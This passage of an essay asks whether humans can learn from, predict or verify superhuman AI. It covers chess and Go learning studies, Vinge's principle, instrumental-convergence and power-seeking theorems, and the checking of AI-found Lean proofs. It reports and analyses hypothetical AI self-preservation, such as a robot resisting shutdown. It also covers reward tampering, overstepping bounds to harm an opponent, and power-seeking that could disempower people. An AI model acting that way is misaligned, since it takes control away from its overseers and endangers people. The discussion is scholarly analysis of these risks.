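Each grandmaster first tried to find the best move in a set of puzzles that covered three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. The four players together found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before seeing the continuations and in 24 of 51 afterwards. One went from none out of 12 to five, while another only went from six out of 16 to seven out of 15. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed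 the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then moved the bishop back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, so White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Without that advance, the same plan would have lost. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

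The study had only four players and no comparison group that tried the second set of puzzles without a lesson. The second set may have been easier, or the lesson may just have encouraged the players to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues doubt that the encouragement explains much, since players at this level look for strange moves anyway, but they call their result only a proof of concept.

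The lesson also contained no explanations in words. Schut and colleagues taught with examples to avoid inventing a language for the concepts, and they warn that their descriptions may not capture the full depth of the ideas. The players seem to have learned to apply something that nobody could state exactly. This is evidence that outsiders could acquire some of the insiders' skills, but weaker evidence that they would understand the insiders' reasons.

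The new ideas may also have been fairly close to what the players already knew. As a rough proxy for the number of concepts, Schut and colleagues counted the independent directions that games filled in the network's internal space. AlphaZero's games filled about 5% more than human games in one late layer and about 3% more in another. However, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper layers that make it strong. A program's early layers can apparently hold ideas that people share, while its deeper layers hold ideas that are much harder to match to human ones.

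### Go players after AlphaGo

Evidence from Go covers far more people. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The professionals made better decisions after AlphaGo, even when their moves differed from the ones an AI would have chosen, so memorising the AI's moves could not explain all of the improvement.

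The review *Computers and chess masters* describes two further studies. In one, the quality of moves stayed roughly level until early 2017, when a free program of the new kind came out. Move quality then rose by about two percentage points in less than two years and levelled off, with younger players gaining considerably more than older ones. In the other study, Go players in the Korean army who had no access to such programs did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. This makes it likely that the programs caused the improvement.

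The professionals had learned from the programs but still played far worse than they did. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human has reached an Elo rating above 3,900, whereas a later program, AlphaGo Zero, reached 5,185. By the usual formula for predicting results from Elo ratings, a human that far behind would win about one game in 1,600.

The programs also improved faster than people could learn from them. In 2017, one version of AlphaGo beat the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0. According to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*, that version lost to AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11 a few months later. The beaten version's ideas were still worth learning, because it was much stronger than any human. But someone who spent two years studying it would have become an expert on an obsolete program. The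 grandmasters in the AlphaZero experiment avoided this problem because the program they studied did not change.

Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, examined how complex a position professionals are willing to play. They used a Go program to predict who would end up controlling each point on the board. They then repeatedly added a stone at random and recorded which groups of stones and disputed areas changed together. From these links they calculated a number they called tension. When tension is low, a player can think about each fight separately, but when it is high, one move can affect several fights.

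Tension in professional Go games was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007. It began to rise after 2008, as earlier Go programs were getting stronger, then peaked between 2016 and 2019 and settled above its earlier level. The rise began before AlphaGo, though AlphaGo may have strengthened it. Modern professionals play positions almost as entangled as those of the strong program Leela Zero. But in evenly balanced games, the professionals' error rate climbs through the late middlegame as fights accumulate, while the rate for computer programs seems to stay low.

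Cerioli and colleagues conclude that people have learned to play in more complex positions but still handle the complexity less well than programs do. This is a problem for Hanson's point about groups, because people cannot easily divide a highly entangled position among themselves.

### Hard to find, easy to learn

An idea can be very hard to discover but easy to learn, and Hanson's case is strongest if much of the insiders' knowledge is like that. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, tested such an idea on 1,155 people. Participants made ten moves through a network of linked points, and each link gained or lost them some reward. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach links worth 400 points each. People rarely found it because they tend to avoid early losses, but a machine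 learned it in less than five minutes.

The researchers set up 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. After the first generation, each player chose someone from the previous generation, then watched and copied that player's moves. In the 15 all-human groups, only one of 600 people discovered the best strategy, and four others learned it from that person. The other 15 groups each had three machines in the first generation and none afterwards. By the last generation, every player's chain of teachers led back to a machine, and nine of these groups still had people using the strategy.

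In each later generation of the groups that had started with machines, about 30% to 50% of players described the strategy in writing, so at least some of them understood it and were not just copying moves. But the researchers had designed the task so that a single sentence could express the best strategy, and six groups still failed to keep it.

Brinkmann and colleagues contrast such strategies with AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold performs at a superhuman level, but so far it has not given scientists new intuitions about how proteins fold, whereas AlphaGo did give players new intuitions about Go. A Go player can try an unfamiliar move the same evening and soon find out whether it works. Biologists can use AlphaFold's predictions, but they still have to run the program whenever they need the shape of another protein.

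## The case that outcomes can be predicted without following the steps

Outsiders might still predict how a singularity would end even if they could not follow an explanation of what the insiders were doing. Bostrom defended this possibility in *Singularity and Predictability*, his contribution to the 1998 symposium. He objected that people without any foresight would have no reason to steer events, then named some things that people could foresee with reasonable confidence.

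Bostrom expected a superintelligence to start colonising space in a sphere expanding at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also thought that if several independent agents competed, economic rationality would make some of their behaviour predictable. Economists often make such predictions without knowing how a trade works. An economist who has never baked can predict that if many bakers compete for the same customers, bread will sell for little more than it costs to make. Bostrom suspected, though, that there might not be several competing agents.

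Bostrom also described a way to make more detailed forecasts. People will either build the first superintelligences or become them, so they can influence what those minds value. With advanced technology, the minds could make the world fit their values very closely. A forecaster could list the values that the most influential people are likely to hold at that time, and work out which state of the world would realise each value most fully. In this view, which he called the track hypothesis, each value corresponds to a track, and once events are on a track they will reach its end state whatever happens on the way. If the winning value were pleasure, for example, the superintelligence would turn all the matter within its reach into whatever structures contain the most pleasure.

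Bostrom admitted that a forecaster who knew the winning value might still be unable to work out which structures would maximise it. The hypothesis also assumes that a superintelligence has the values its makers intend and keeps them. Bostrom thought it would have unintended values only if somebody made a serious mistake, and that it would not change its most fundamental values. In his view, the idea that a clever enough being will rebel and choose a worthier purpose reflects human psychology at most. A superintelligence could exist solely to turn the universe into park benches, though he found it hard to imagine why anyone would build it that way.

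Engineers have since found that ordinary mistakes can produce unintended goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes several cases. An agent that learned to open chests with keys also came to value the keys, and where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, put a bucket over its head. A forecaster who relied on the designers' intentions would have been wrong both times. Thorstad notes that many such examples involve very simple systems, and expects these errors to become rarer as systems grow more capable and train on more varied situations. If so, Bostrom's method would work best for the most advanced minds, but it would still depend on successful training.

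### Physical limits and rough models

The physicist Michael Nielsen, another contributor to the symposium, wrote that calling an event predictable means we do not give every possible future the same probability. Before the 1996 American presidential election, for example, people could reasonably consider it very likely, though not certain, that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole. On this definition, a forecaster can make progress just by ruling some futures out.

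Physics rules out some outcomes. Under Einstein's special theory of relativity, anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past, so such signals are very probably impossible, even for superhuman minds. If insiders settled near a star ten light years away, outsiders on Earth would wait at least twenty years for the answer to a question. In 1982, two groups of researchers showed that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. They used only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s, so Nielsen expected people to find further limits in the physics they already have.

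Computation has limits too. Nielsen's example was Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of working out what a huge logic circuit will output from a compact description of it. Theorists have proved that no ordinary computer can solve it efficiently. A superhuman mind could solve small cases, but even moderately large ones would need more time and space than it could have.

Outsiders can use such limits to work out what insiders cannot do, but insiders might still do a huge range of things. Knowing that a car will never exceed the speed of light doesn't help anyone guess where its driver is going. Nielsen himself was unsure whether people could say much about the social, political and economic institutions of such a future, since these are hard to forecast even in our own society.

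In the email discussion that followed the symposium, Finney argued that we could expect to draw some simple conclusions about how posthumans will behave without truly understanding their thoughts, because a very rough model of a superior mind can be good enough. He was responding to the common claim that posthumans will be to us as we are to insects, and that we therefore have no hope of analysing them. Finney replied that insects probably do not understand anything, so the comparison should be with the working model of the world built into their instincts. He thought this model copes with humans about as well as with everything else. A butterfly flees from large animals, including people, some of whom do want to catch it. Fleas, lice, ants and cockroaches have thrived alongside us.

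But the insects had an advantage that outsiders would lack. Natural selection fitted their instincts to large animals over millions of years, as countless insects with worse instincts died. Outsiders would have no such history with the insiders, who would also keep changing. Even well-tested instincts fail when people do something new, as when a road crew lays asphalt over an ants' nest.

### Knowing the result but not the moves

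Chess gives a clearer example of a successful forecast about a superior player. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, explains why such a player's moves are hard to predict. It uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's moves could play at least as well by making those moves. Weaker players, including Deep Blue's programmers, therefore cannot always predict them.

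Vinge's principle applies only where perfect play is out of reach, so it does not cover noughts and crosses. It also allows some moves to be predicted. A club player can often see that Deep Blue will recapture a queen, but there must be enough other moves that the player cannot foresee.

A reader of the *Vinge's Principle* entry objected that a patient person could work through Deep Blue's program on paper and so predict every move. This is true, and it resembles Hanson's point about slow computers that run the same program as fast ones. But Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person working through one position a second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search.

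Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes how, as a chess program gets stronger, we become less sure of its next move and more sure that it will win. Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its moves, but they knew it would choose moves aimed at winning.

The Elo rating system uses ratings based on past results to predict how players will score against each other. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), with a win counting as one point and a draw as half a point. For a gap of 400 points, this is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. For a gap of 800 points, it is 1/1.01, or about 99 points from 100 games.

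Suppose a spectator at one of these games has an even chance of guessing each of the stronger player's moves. If the game lasts 40 moves, the chance of guessing all of them is 1 in 2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. Yet the spectator can predict the winner with great confidence from the two players' ratings alone.

A forecast of the result need not be built up from forecasts of the moves. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. Before each turn, you write down how likely you think Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random according to your list. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but you should expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue because you know how each one selects its moves. If Deep Blue makes a move that you thought unlikely, you should suspect that it has found something good that you missed,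 whereas RandomBlue has probably blundered if it does the same.

### What the chess forecast depends on

The spectator knows that the stronger player is trying to win, and the rules of chess define winning the same way for both players. The board also has only 64 squares, and each side has a limited number of legal moves. A forecast about insiders might lack one or more of these advantages.

The skill of a chess program as strong as Deep Blue makes one outcome very likely, but only someone who knows the program's goal can tell which one. If somebody secretly changed that goal to getting its king to the far corner of the board, win or lose, the spectator's forecast of the result would be worthless, even though the program would be as capable as before.

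The measure of success matters even when the goal seems obvious. Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, pointed out that a chess robot will contain some kind of register that counts its wins. If its designers make its goal to maximize that number, the robot can stop playing chess and increase the number directly. An outsider who predicted that the robot would succeed would then be right by the robot's measure, even though it had not won the games they expected.

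Without a bounded domain, outsiders may foresee the intended result but miss the means and the side effects. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that a perfect noughts-and-crosses program can at best draw against a competent human. But if the program could turn its circuits into a radio transmitter, it might reach the internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent. Another Arbital example is a sketch of an air conditioner shown to people of the eleventh century. They would not recognise it as a way to cool a house, because they would not know the physics behind it. If they trusted the inventor, they could still predict that the house would become cool, but not that this would involve power stations.

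Goals may also change while a mind improves itself. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to protect their goals, because a system that loves books would serve its current goal badly if it came to want to burn them. He admits a few exceptions, such as an agent in a conflict that might give itself a desire to take revenge on anyone who harms it, regardless of the consequences, and reveal this desire to deter its opponents.

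Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, question whether rationality requires an agent to protect its goals. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to pursue any goal it has. Omohundro could reply that the agent still has the goal just before the change, and can see that the change would harm that goal. This is a good reason to expect many agents to resist such changes, but a forecaster also has to know that the agent will foresee the change and be able to prevent it.

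Insiders would also face a version of Vinge's principle. A mind that designs a smarter successor has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will do. It must rely on general reasons to think the successor will share its goals, and those reasons could be wrong. Even a small risk adds up over many generations. If each generation had a 99% chance of passing its goals on intact, the goals would have about a 90% chance of surviving ten generations but only a 37% chance of surviving a hundred. A process that sped up as in the doubling schedule could go through many of its later generations in a very short time, as measured from outside.

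Competition poses a different problem, because ability doesn't identify the winner when all the competitors are equally able. If eight equally strong players enter a tournament, each has a one in eight chance of winning, and adding a thousand points to all their ratings would not change the odds. Economics can sometimes help, as Bostrom suggested, since a forecaster may be able to predict prices or the use of resources without knowing which competitor will win. But the track hypothesis depends on which values win, and if evenly matched agents had different values, outsiders could not tell which track the world would take.

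### Aims that serve almost any goal

Some writers have tried to predict what superhuman minds will do without knowing their goals. They look for convergent instrumental goals, which would help an agent achieve almost any final goal (one it values for its own sake). Similarly, a traveller packing for an unknown destination will probably take money, because it is useful almost everywhere.

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain aims unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. A chess robot cannot play if it is off, so it will try to stop people from switching it off. It will also try to acquire more space, time, matter and energy, because almost every goal is easier to achieve with more of them. In 2012, Bostrom gave the idea its standard definition. He listed the convergent goals as survival, keeping one's final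 goals, improving one's own thinking, developing technology and acquiring resources.

Omohundro's argument assumes that advanced systems will become rational in the economist's sense. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever, wasting resources. According to a theorem in economics, an agent can avoid all such losses only if it behaves as though it maximises expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Competitors and natural selection remove only the weaknesses that somebody is currently exploiting, but Omohundro argued that a self-improving machine would look for all of its own weaknesses and try to remove them.

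If convergent goals exist, outsiders could know more about insiders' methods than about their purposes. Arbital describes a hypothetical discovery of a huge alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables. We could infer that its builders wanted to move energy efficiently without knowing what the energy was for. This partly answers Hutter's doubt that outsiders watching a transformation of matter would recognise intelligence in it, at least while the machine still had parts they could examine.

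Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a blog post from a project at Utrecht University, objects to the chess robot example. It argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the set of positions and moves that the program searches. More computing power would let the program search that set more deeply, but would never lead it to consider the off switch. The objection is sound for ordinary chess programs, but Omohundro's robot needs a goal about the world, such as playing good chess for as long as possible, and a model of the world that includes itself. An insider that designs computers would also need such a model, so the objection gives outsiders little reassurance about a self-improving process.

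### What the theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to prove a version of the idea in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They used a standard model from reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves among a finite number of states and earns a fixed reward for each step it spends in a given state. An optimal agent chooses the path that earns the most reward.

A small example shows how their reasoning works. Suppose an agent can either shut down and stay in that one state forever, or enter a room with two states and stay forever in whichever it prefers. The three states have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders, and one of the room's states has it in the other four. An agent that cares about the long run should therefore enter the room in two-thirds of the orders. If the room had 99 states, the figure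 would be 99%.

Turner and colleagues proved general results of this kind. Whenever one set of options contains a copy of another, the larger set is best under at least as many arrangements of the rewards as the smaller one. They also defined an agent's power in a state s:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the most reward the agent can collect from s onwards, and the average is over many possible reward functions. γ is a number between zero and one that sets how much future rewards count. R(s) is the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. If each state's reward is a random number between zero and one, an agent that has shut down has a power of ½, while one that can choose which of two states to stay in forever has a power of ⅔.

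In many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open and avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues gave Pac-Man as an example. When a ghost catches the player, the game ends in a single state, while a living player can reach thousands of others. Most reward functions would therefore favour staying alive, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score.

They also stated the limits of their work. The theorems cover only optimal behaviour in finite models, and real systems rarely learn optimal behaviour. The count treats all arrangements of the rewards as equally important, although designers usually try to choose good ones. They only conjectured that such agents would gather resources at others' expense, and said they did not yet formally understand when power-seeking agents would disempower others.

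Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, proved more general results for agents that maximise expected utility. He assumed complete ignorance of their goals, so that any pattern of values is as likely to apply to one set of outcomes as to another. If one position offers everything a second does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first than the second. If the first extends the agent's options in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

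Most real choices open some options and close others, and Tarsney proved that no measure of power can rank them all. A case with four possible outcomes shows why. In position A, the agent can eliminate one outcome, leaving each of the others with probability 1/3. In position B, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others with 1/6. An agent that wants only to avoid one disaster prefers A, because it can eliminate the disaster there, while in B the disaster keeps a probability of 1/6. An agent that wants only one particular outcome prefers B, because it gets that outcome with probability 1/2 instead of 1/3. A forecaster who doesn't know the agent's goals therefore can't tell which position gives it more power.

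Tarsney concluded that the idea of convergent power-seeking is partly true but may be of limited use for prediction. It works best for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome suits almost any goal. It may be little help in predicting agents with many rivals, where none can get that much power and trying to is risky. Outsiders could therefore predict a single dominant superintelligence more easily than a society of rivals.

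### The assumptions in dispute

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also imagined an agent with random desires, but found much weaker tendencies. He distinguishes what is useful to have from what is rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help him achieve his ends, but he is not likely to try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, a superintelligence that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to gather resources first, because that would delay the milk.

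Gallow found that an agent with random desires is as likely to prefer one act as the other in any single choice between two. When there are more than two acts, the agent is somewhat more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance. He also found slight tendencies to preserve one's desires and to choose acts that offer more choices later, but no tendency towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. Self-improvement may even leave more to chance because, by Vinge's principle, an agent cannot know what it will choose once it is smarter.

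Gallow and Tarsney disagree partly because they describe outcomes differently. Tarsney supposes, as an idealisation, that an agent that survives and does nothing gets the same outcome as one that has been switched off. A surviving agent can then get any outcome that shutdown offers, and others besides. Gallow's agent can care about how results come about, so surviving and doing nothing is a different outcome from being switched off, and the agent might prefer either. Real agents can care about means too, but if an agent cared about them only slightly compared with results, Tarsney's idealisation would be nearly correct.

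Thorstad questions the counting by replacing shutdown, in the example with three states, with Dreamland, a large set of harmless states that the agent can never leave. In each one, the agent counts sheep in a slightly different way. If Dreamland has 98 states and the room has two, 98% of the possible arrangements of the rewards put the best state in Dreamland. By the reasoning that made shutdown unattractive, most agents should now choose to count sheep forever. If that seems absurd because the sheep-counting states are all alike, then the number of states is not a good guide to what an agent would do.

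He also argues that we should not imagine an agent's values as a random shuffle. He values helping an old lady across the street and strongly disvalues robbing her. Swapping these values would produce a robber, but that does not mean he could easily have become one. His upbringing and ability to learn made his actual values far more likely, and training might do the same for a machine. As evidence, he reports that when he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer sooner, it refused on moral grounds. A model's answer in conversation is weak evidence of what it would do as an agent with a long task and real powers. Even so, a forecaster who knows how a mind was trained knows something about its goals.

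Thorstad thinks the step from pursuing some power to pursuing enough to disempower humanity needs a separate argument. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin raises a difficulty with an earlier step. Arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it means for an act to promote a goal, and Sharadin considers whether the existing accounts can support the arguments' conclusions about danger.

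The forecast that insiders will seek power thus depends on treating their goals as random, assuming they care mainly about results, and choosing a way to count those results. Tarsney says that even a 50% chance of a power-seeking superintelligence would be more than enough to worry about. That is right as a matter of safety, but a 50% chance is very little help in predicting what insiders will do.

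### The silence of the sky

Outsiders may already have some evidence about advanced minds. If other civilisations exist, some could have passed through a singularity long ago. The physicist Enrico Fermi is said to have asked why, if they exist, we see no sign of them. In the symposium, Bostrom rejected Vinge's suggestion that such civilisations are too strange for any interaction. He expected superintelligences to expand through space, which should make them very noticeable.

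Bostrom's forecast implies that expansion would be quick by astronomical standards. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so a civilisation that spread at half the speed of light could cross it in about 200,000 years, a tiny fraction of the galaxy's age of more than ten billion years. A civilisation that began to expand at that speed anywhere in the galaxy a million years ago would have reached us by now.

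We see nothing of the kind, but this does not show that Vinge was right. Perhaps no other civilisation in our galaxy has reached this stage, or perhaps those that approached it destroyed themselves, which was the explanation Vinge preferred by 1998. His earlier explanation, that civilisations become too strange to notice, also has to apply to every one of them, because if even one had colonised the galaxy instead, we would know about it.

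The silence is even weaker evidence about more distant galaxies, because a fast expansion would arrive soon after the first light from it. If colonists set out from a million light years away at half the speed of light, they would arrive a million years after the first light from their departure, so astronomers would have plenty of time to notice them. At 99% of the speed of light, they would arrive only about 10,000 years after that light. There might also be no outsiders to report the expansion in places it had already reached.

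Whether to expect expansion depends on how strongly different goals lead to the same aims. Bostrom's prediction seems safe if nearly every goal is better served by more matter and energy, but less safe if many minds are easily satisfied or care more about other things than growth. Nielsen remarked that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president, and that superintelligent machines might take up some niche that humans hardly use. Even so, one civilisation with a boundless goal, such as making as many park benches as possible, would be enough to produce the expansion Bostrom predicted.

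## Whether outsiders can check what they cannot follow

Outsiders may be able to check the results insiders hand over even if they cannunderstand the insiders' methods or foresee their next step. They do not need to keep pace, because a finished result stays the same while they examine it. Checking a result can also take far less work than finding it.

### Why checking can be cheap

Suppose somebody asks for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 62,615,533. A person who tries dividing by each prime number in turn will find the first, 7,907, on the 999th attempt. Checking the answer, 7,907 and 7,919, takes a single multiplication. The check is the same whether the numbers came from a long search, a lucky guess or a method that nobody outside could understand.

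Finding an answer can be much harder than checking it. In the problem called 3-SAT, a host needs a guest list that meets every one of a set of conditions, each with three ways to satisfy it, such as "Ann comes, or Ben comes, or Carl stays away". With 100 possible guests there are 2¹⁰⁰ lists, or about 10³⁰, but any one of them can be checked quickly against each condition. No one has proved whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. This is the P versus NP question, and most computer scientists expect the answer to be no.

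Many claims cannot be established by a short answer that others can check. For example, no single guest list can show that the host's conditions are impossible to satisfy together, but a formal proof can. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, credits the mathematician David Hilbert with defining a proof as a sequence of statements, each of which is either an axiom of logic or follows from two earlier statements of the form "A" and "if A, then B". The checker confirms one step at a time, so the work depends on the number of steps and not on how ingenious they are. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, explains that people could in theory do this by hand but generally use computers because there are so many steps. The program that does the checking, called a kernel, can be small enough for people to read in full, which lets them trust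 its result without trusting whoever wrote the proof.

### Questioning a more powerful mind

A formal proof may be too long even for a computer to read. In the 1980s, computer scientists found that a weak verifier can sometimes check a claim without such a proof by asking a powerful prover random questions. Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson devised a simple example.

Take two networks with six points each. In network A, the points form a ring. In network B, they form two separate triangles. Both have six links, with two at every point. The prover claims that the networks are really different, so that no renaming of the points would turn one into the other. They then repeat the following steps:

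1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose A or B.
2. The verifier renames the points of the chosen network at random and sends the prover the list of links, for example 1–4, 4–6, 6–1, 2–3, 3–5 and 5–2.
3. The prover names the network it came from. Here 1, 4 and 6 form a triangle, so the answer is B.
4. The verifier compares the answer with the coin.

If the claim is true, a capable prover will be right every time. If it is false, a shuffled copy of A looks exactly like a shuffled copy of B, so even a prover of unlimited intelligence can only guess. The chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is 1 in 1,048,576.

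Anyone can see the difference between a ring and two triangles. With thousands of points, the comparison might be far beyond the verifier, but tossing a coin and shuffling names would still be easy. The verifier doesn't need to trust the prover or learn how it tells the networks apart. The twenty answers contain only twenty bits, which a person could take in within about two seconds at the rate Zheng and Meister measured, so the slowness of human speech is hardly an obstacle. But the coin tosses must stay secret, because a prover that could spy on the verifier would pass every round, and outsiders might find it hard to keep secrets from superhuman minds.

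The theorem IP = PSPACE shows how far this method can go. IP is the class of problems for which a prover with unlimited computing power can convince a verifier with limited time and a supply of random numbers. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve, however long it takes, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that the two classes are the same, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan.

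PSPACE includes questions such as whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. To check this directly, a verifier might have to examine every reply to every move. In an interactive proof, the verifier instead turns the claim into one about polynomials, which are expressions such as x² + 3x, and asks the prover about them at random values of x. Two different polynomials whose highest power is 20 can agree at no more than 20 values. If the verifier picks from a billion values, a false polynomial has at most a 20 in a billion chance of matching the true one at the value picked. An insider could convince a much weaker outsider this way that White has a forced win, without the outsider having to go through all the games.

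The theorem also implies that a single prover cannot convince the verifier about anything outside PSPACE. Succinct Circuit Value, Nielsen's example of a problem that even superhuman minds could solve only in small cases, probably lies outside it. A verifier who can question two provers separately can check answers to that problem too, but outsiders would need some way to stop the provers from communicating.

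### Seventeen million lines

In 2026, mathematicians had to check several results that no person had read through. The most famous was the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture which implies that the number of primes below x never differs from a certain smooth formula by much more than the square root of x. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released the proof, which was found with the company's model Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and had no written version for people to read.

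The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of checked mathematics. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two comparison tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement. Several independently written checkers then accepted the proof. Formal proofs show that two of these checkers cannot accept a false proof, provided that set theory is sound. The communities ran the checkers on an inert copy, in case the original files contained malicious code.

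Mathlib's statement was older than the proof, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have worded it to make the task easier. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), a paper on the project that formalized the statement, appeared the year before the proof.

Outsiders repeated the checks on their own machines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes compiling all 175,187 files at the University of Waterloo and confirming that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second kernel checked nearly 1.5 million declarations without finding an error. Rubinstein ran these checks with the help of Claude Code, which is built on the same family of models that found the proof, so confirmation by other people matters. He published his scripts, and others, including Andrew Sutherland at MIT, reached the same conclusion.

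On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. The next day, Rubinstein reported that it had passed all his checks, including a five-hour run with six kernels. Someone who read one line a minute for eight hours a day would need about 97 years to read the original and a little over five months to read the short version.

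Checking a proof is easier than finding one, but it can still require more computing power than an outsider has. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, recalls in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that Anthropic asked him to look at 13 million lines of Lean proving Fermat's Last Theorem. His own computer ran out of memory, and he could compile the code only after Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Outsiders who had to borrow the insiders' computers for every check would have much less reason to trust the results than the dozens of people who compiled the Riemann proof.

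A proof that people can read is not necessarily easier to check. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) recounts that on the day of Alpöge's release, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours, several people using AI models had reported problems. According to *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), about ninety people and their coding agents then translated the draft into Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the whole argument, though people could follow it, rested on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself. Claude's proof was correct, although nobody could follow its reasoning.

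### How far people understand the proofs

Mathematicians still understand little of the Riemann proof. "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true", Buzzard said in a remark that McBurnett quotes. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) ranked three AI-assisted results announced that day by how far people had "digested" them. A proof about the Euler equations of fluid flow came first because people could read it. A proof about the related Navier–Stokes equations came second because its general strategy was clear but it still needed proper writing up. The Riemann proof came last. On a very early look, it seemed to use the full power of modern work in two of the most demanding areas of number theory. Tao expected digestion to take some time, though people could at least ask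 Alpöge for help.

*Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) estimates that a paper giving the proof would be about 60,000 pages long. Alpöge had said there was no paper because it would take more than 250,000 pages, but later admitted that this was a joke. People have since produced much shorter guides. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with three AI systems, aiming to present the argument in the style of classical number theory. It deduces the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further claims, none of which it fully proves. The Lean code contains a complete proof, so these gaps are in the guide. McBurnett also lists a 73-page account that identifies the steps it assumes without proof, and an interactive map linked to the code.

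By the end of November the company Axiom had extended the method to a related hypothesis for families of number systems, though its result depended on three published theorems that nobody had yet formalised in Lean. So the ideas were already usable, at least by people working with AI. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that on 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Thorne, a number theorist, discuss the proof.

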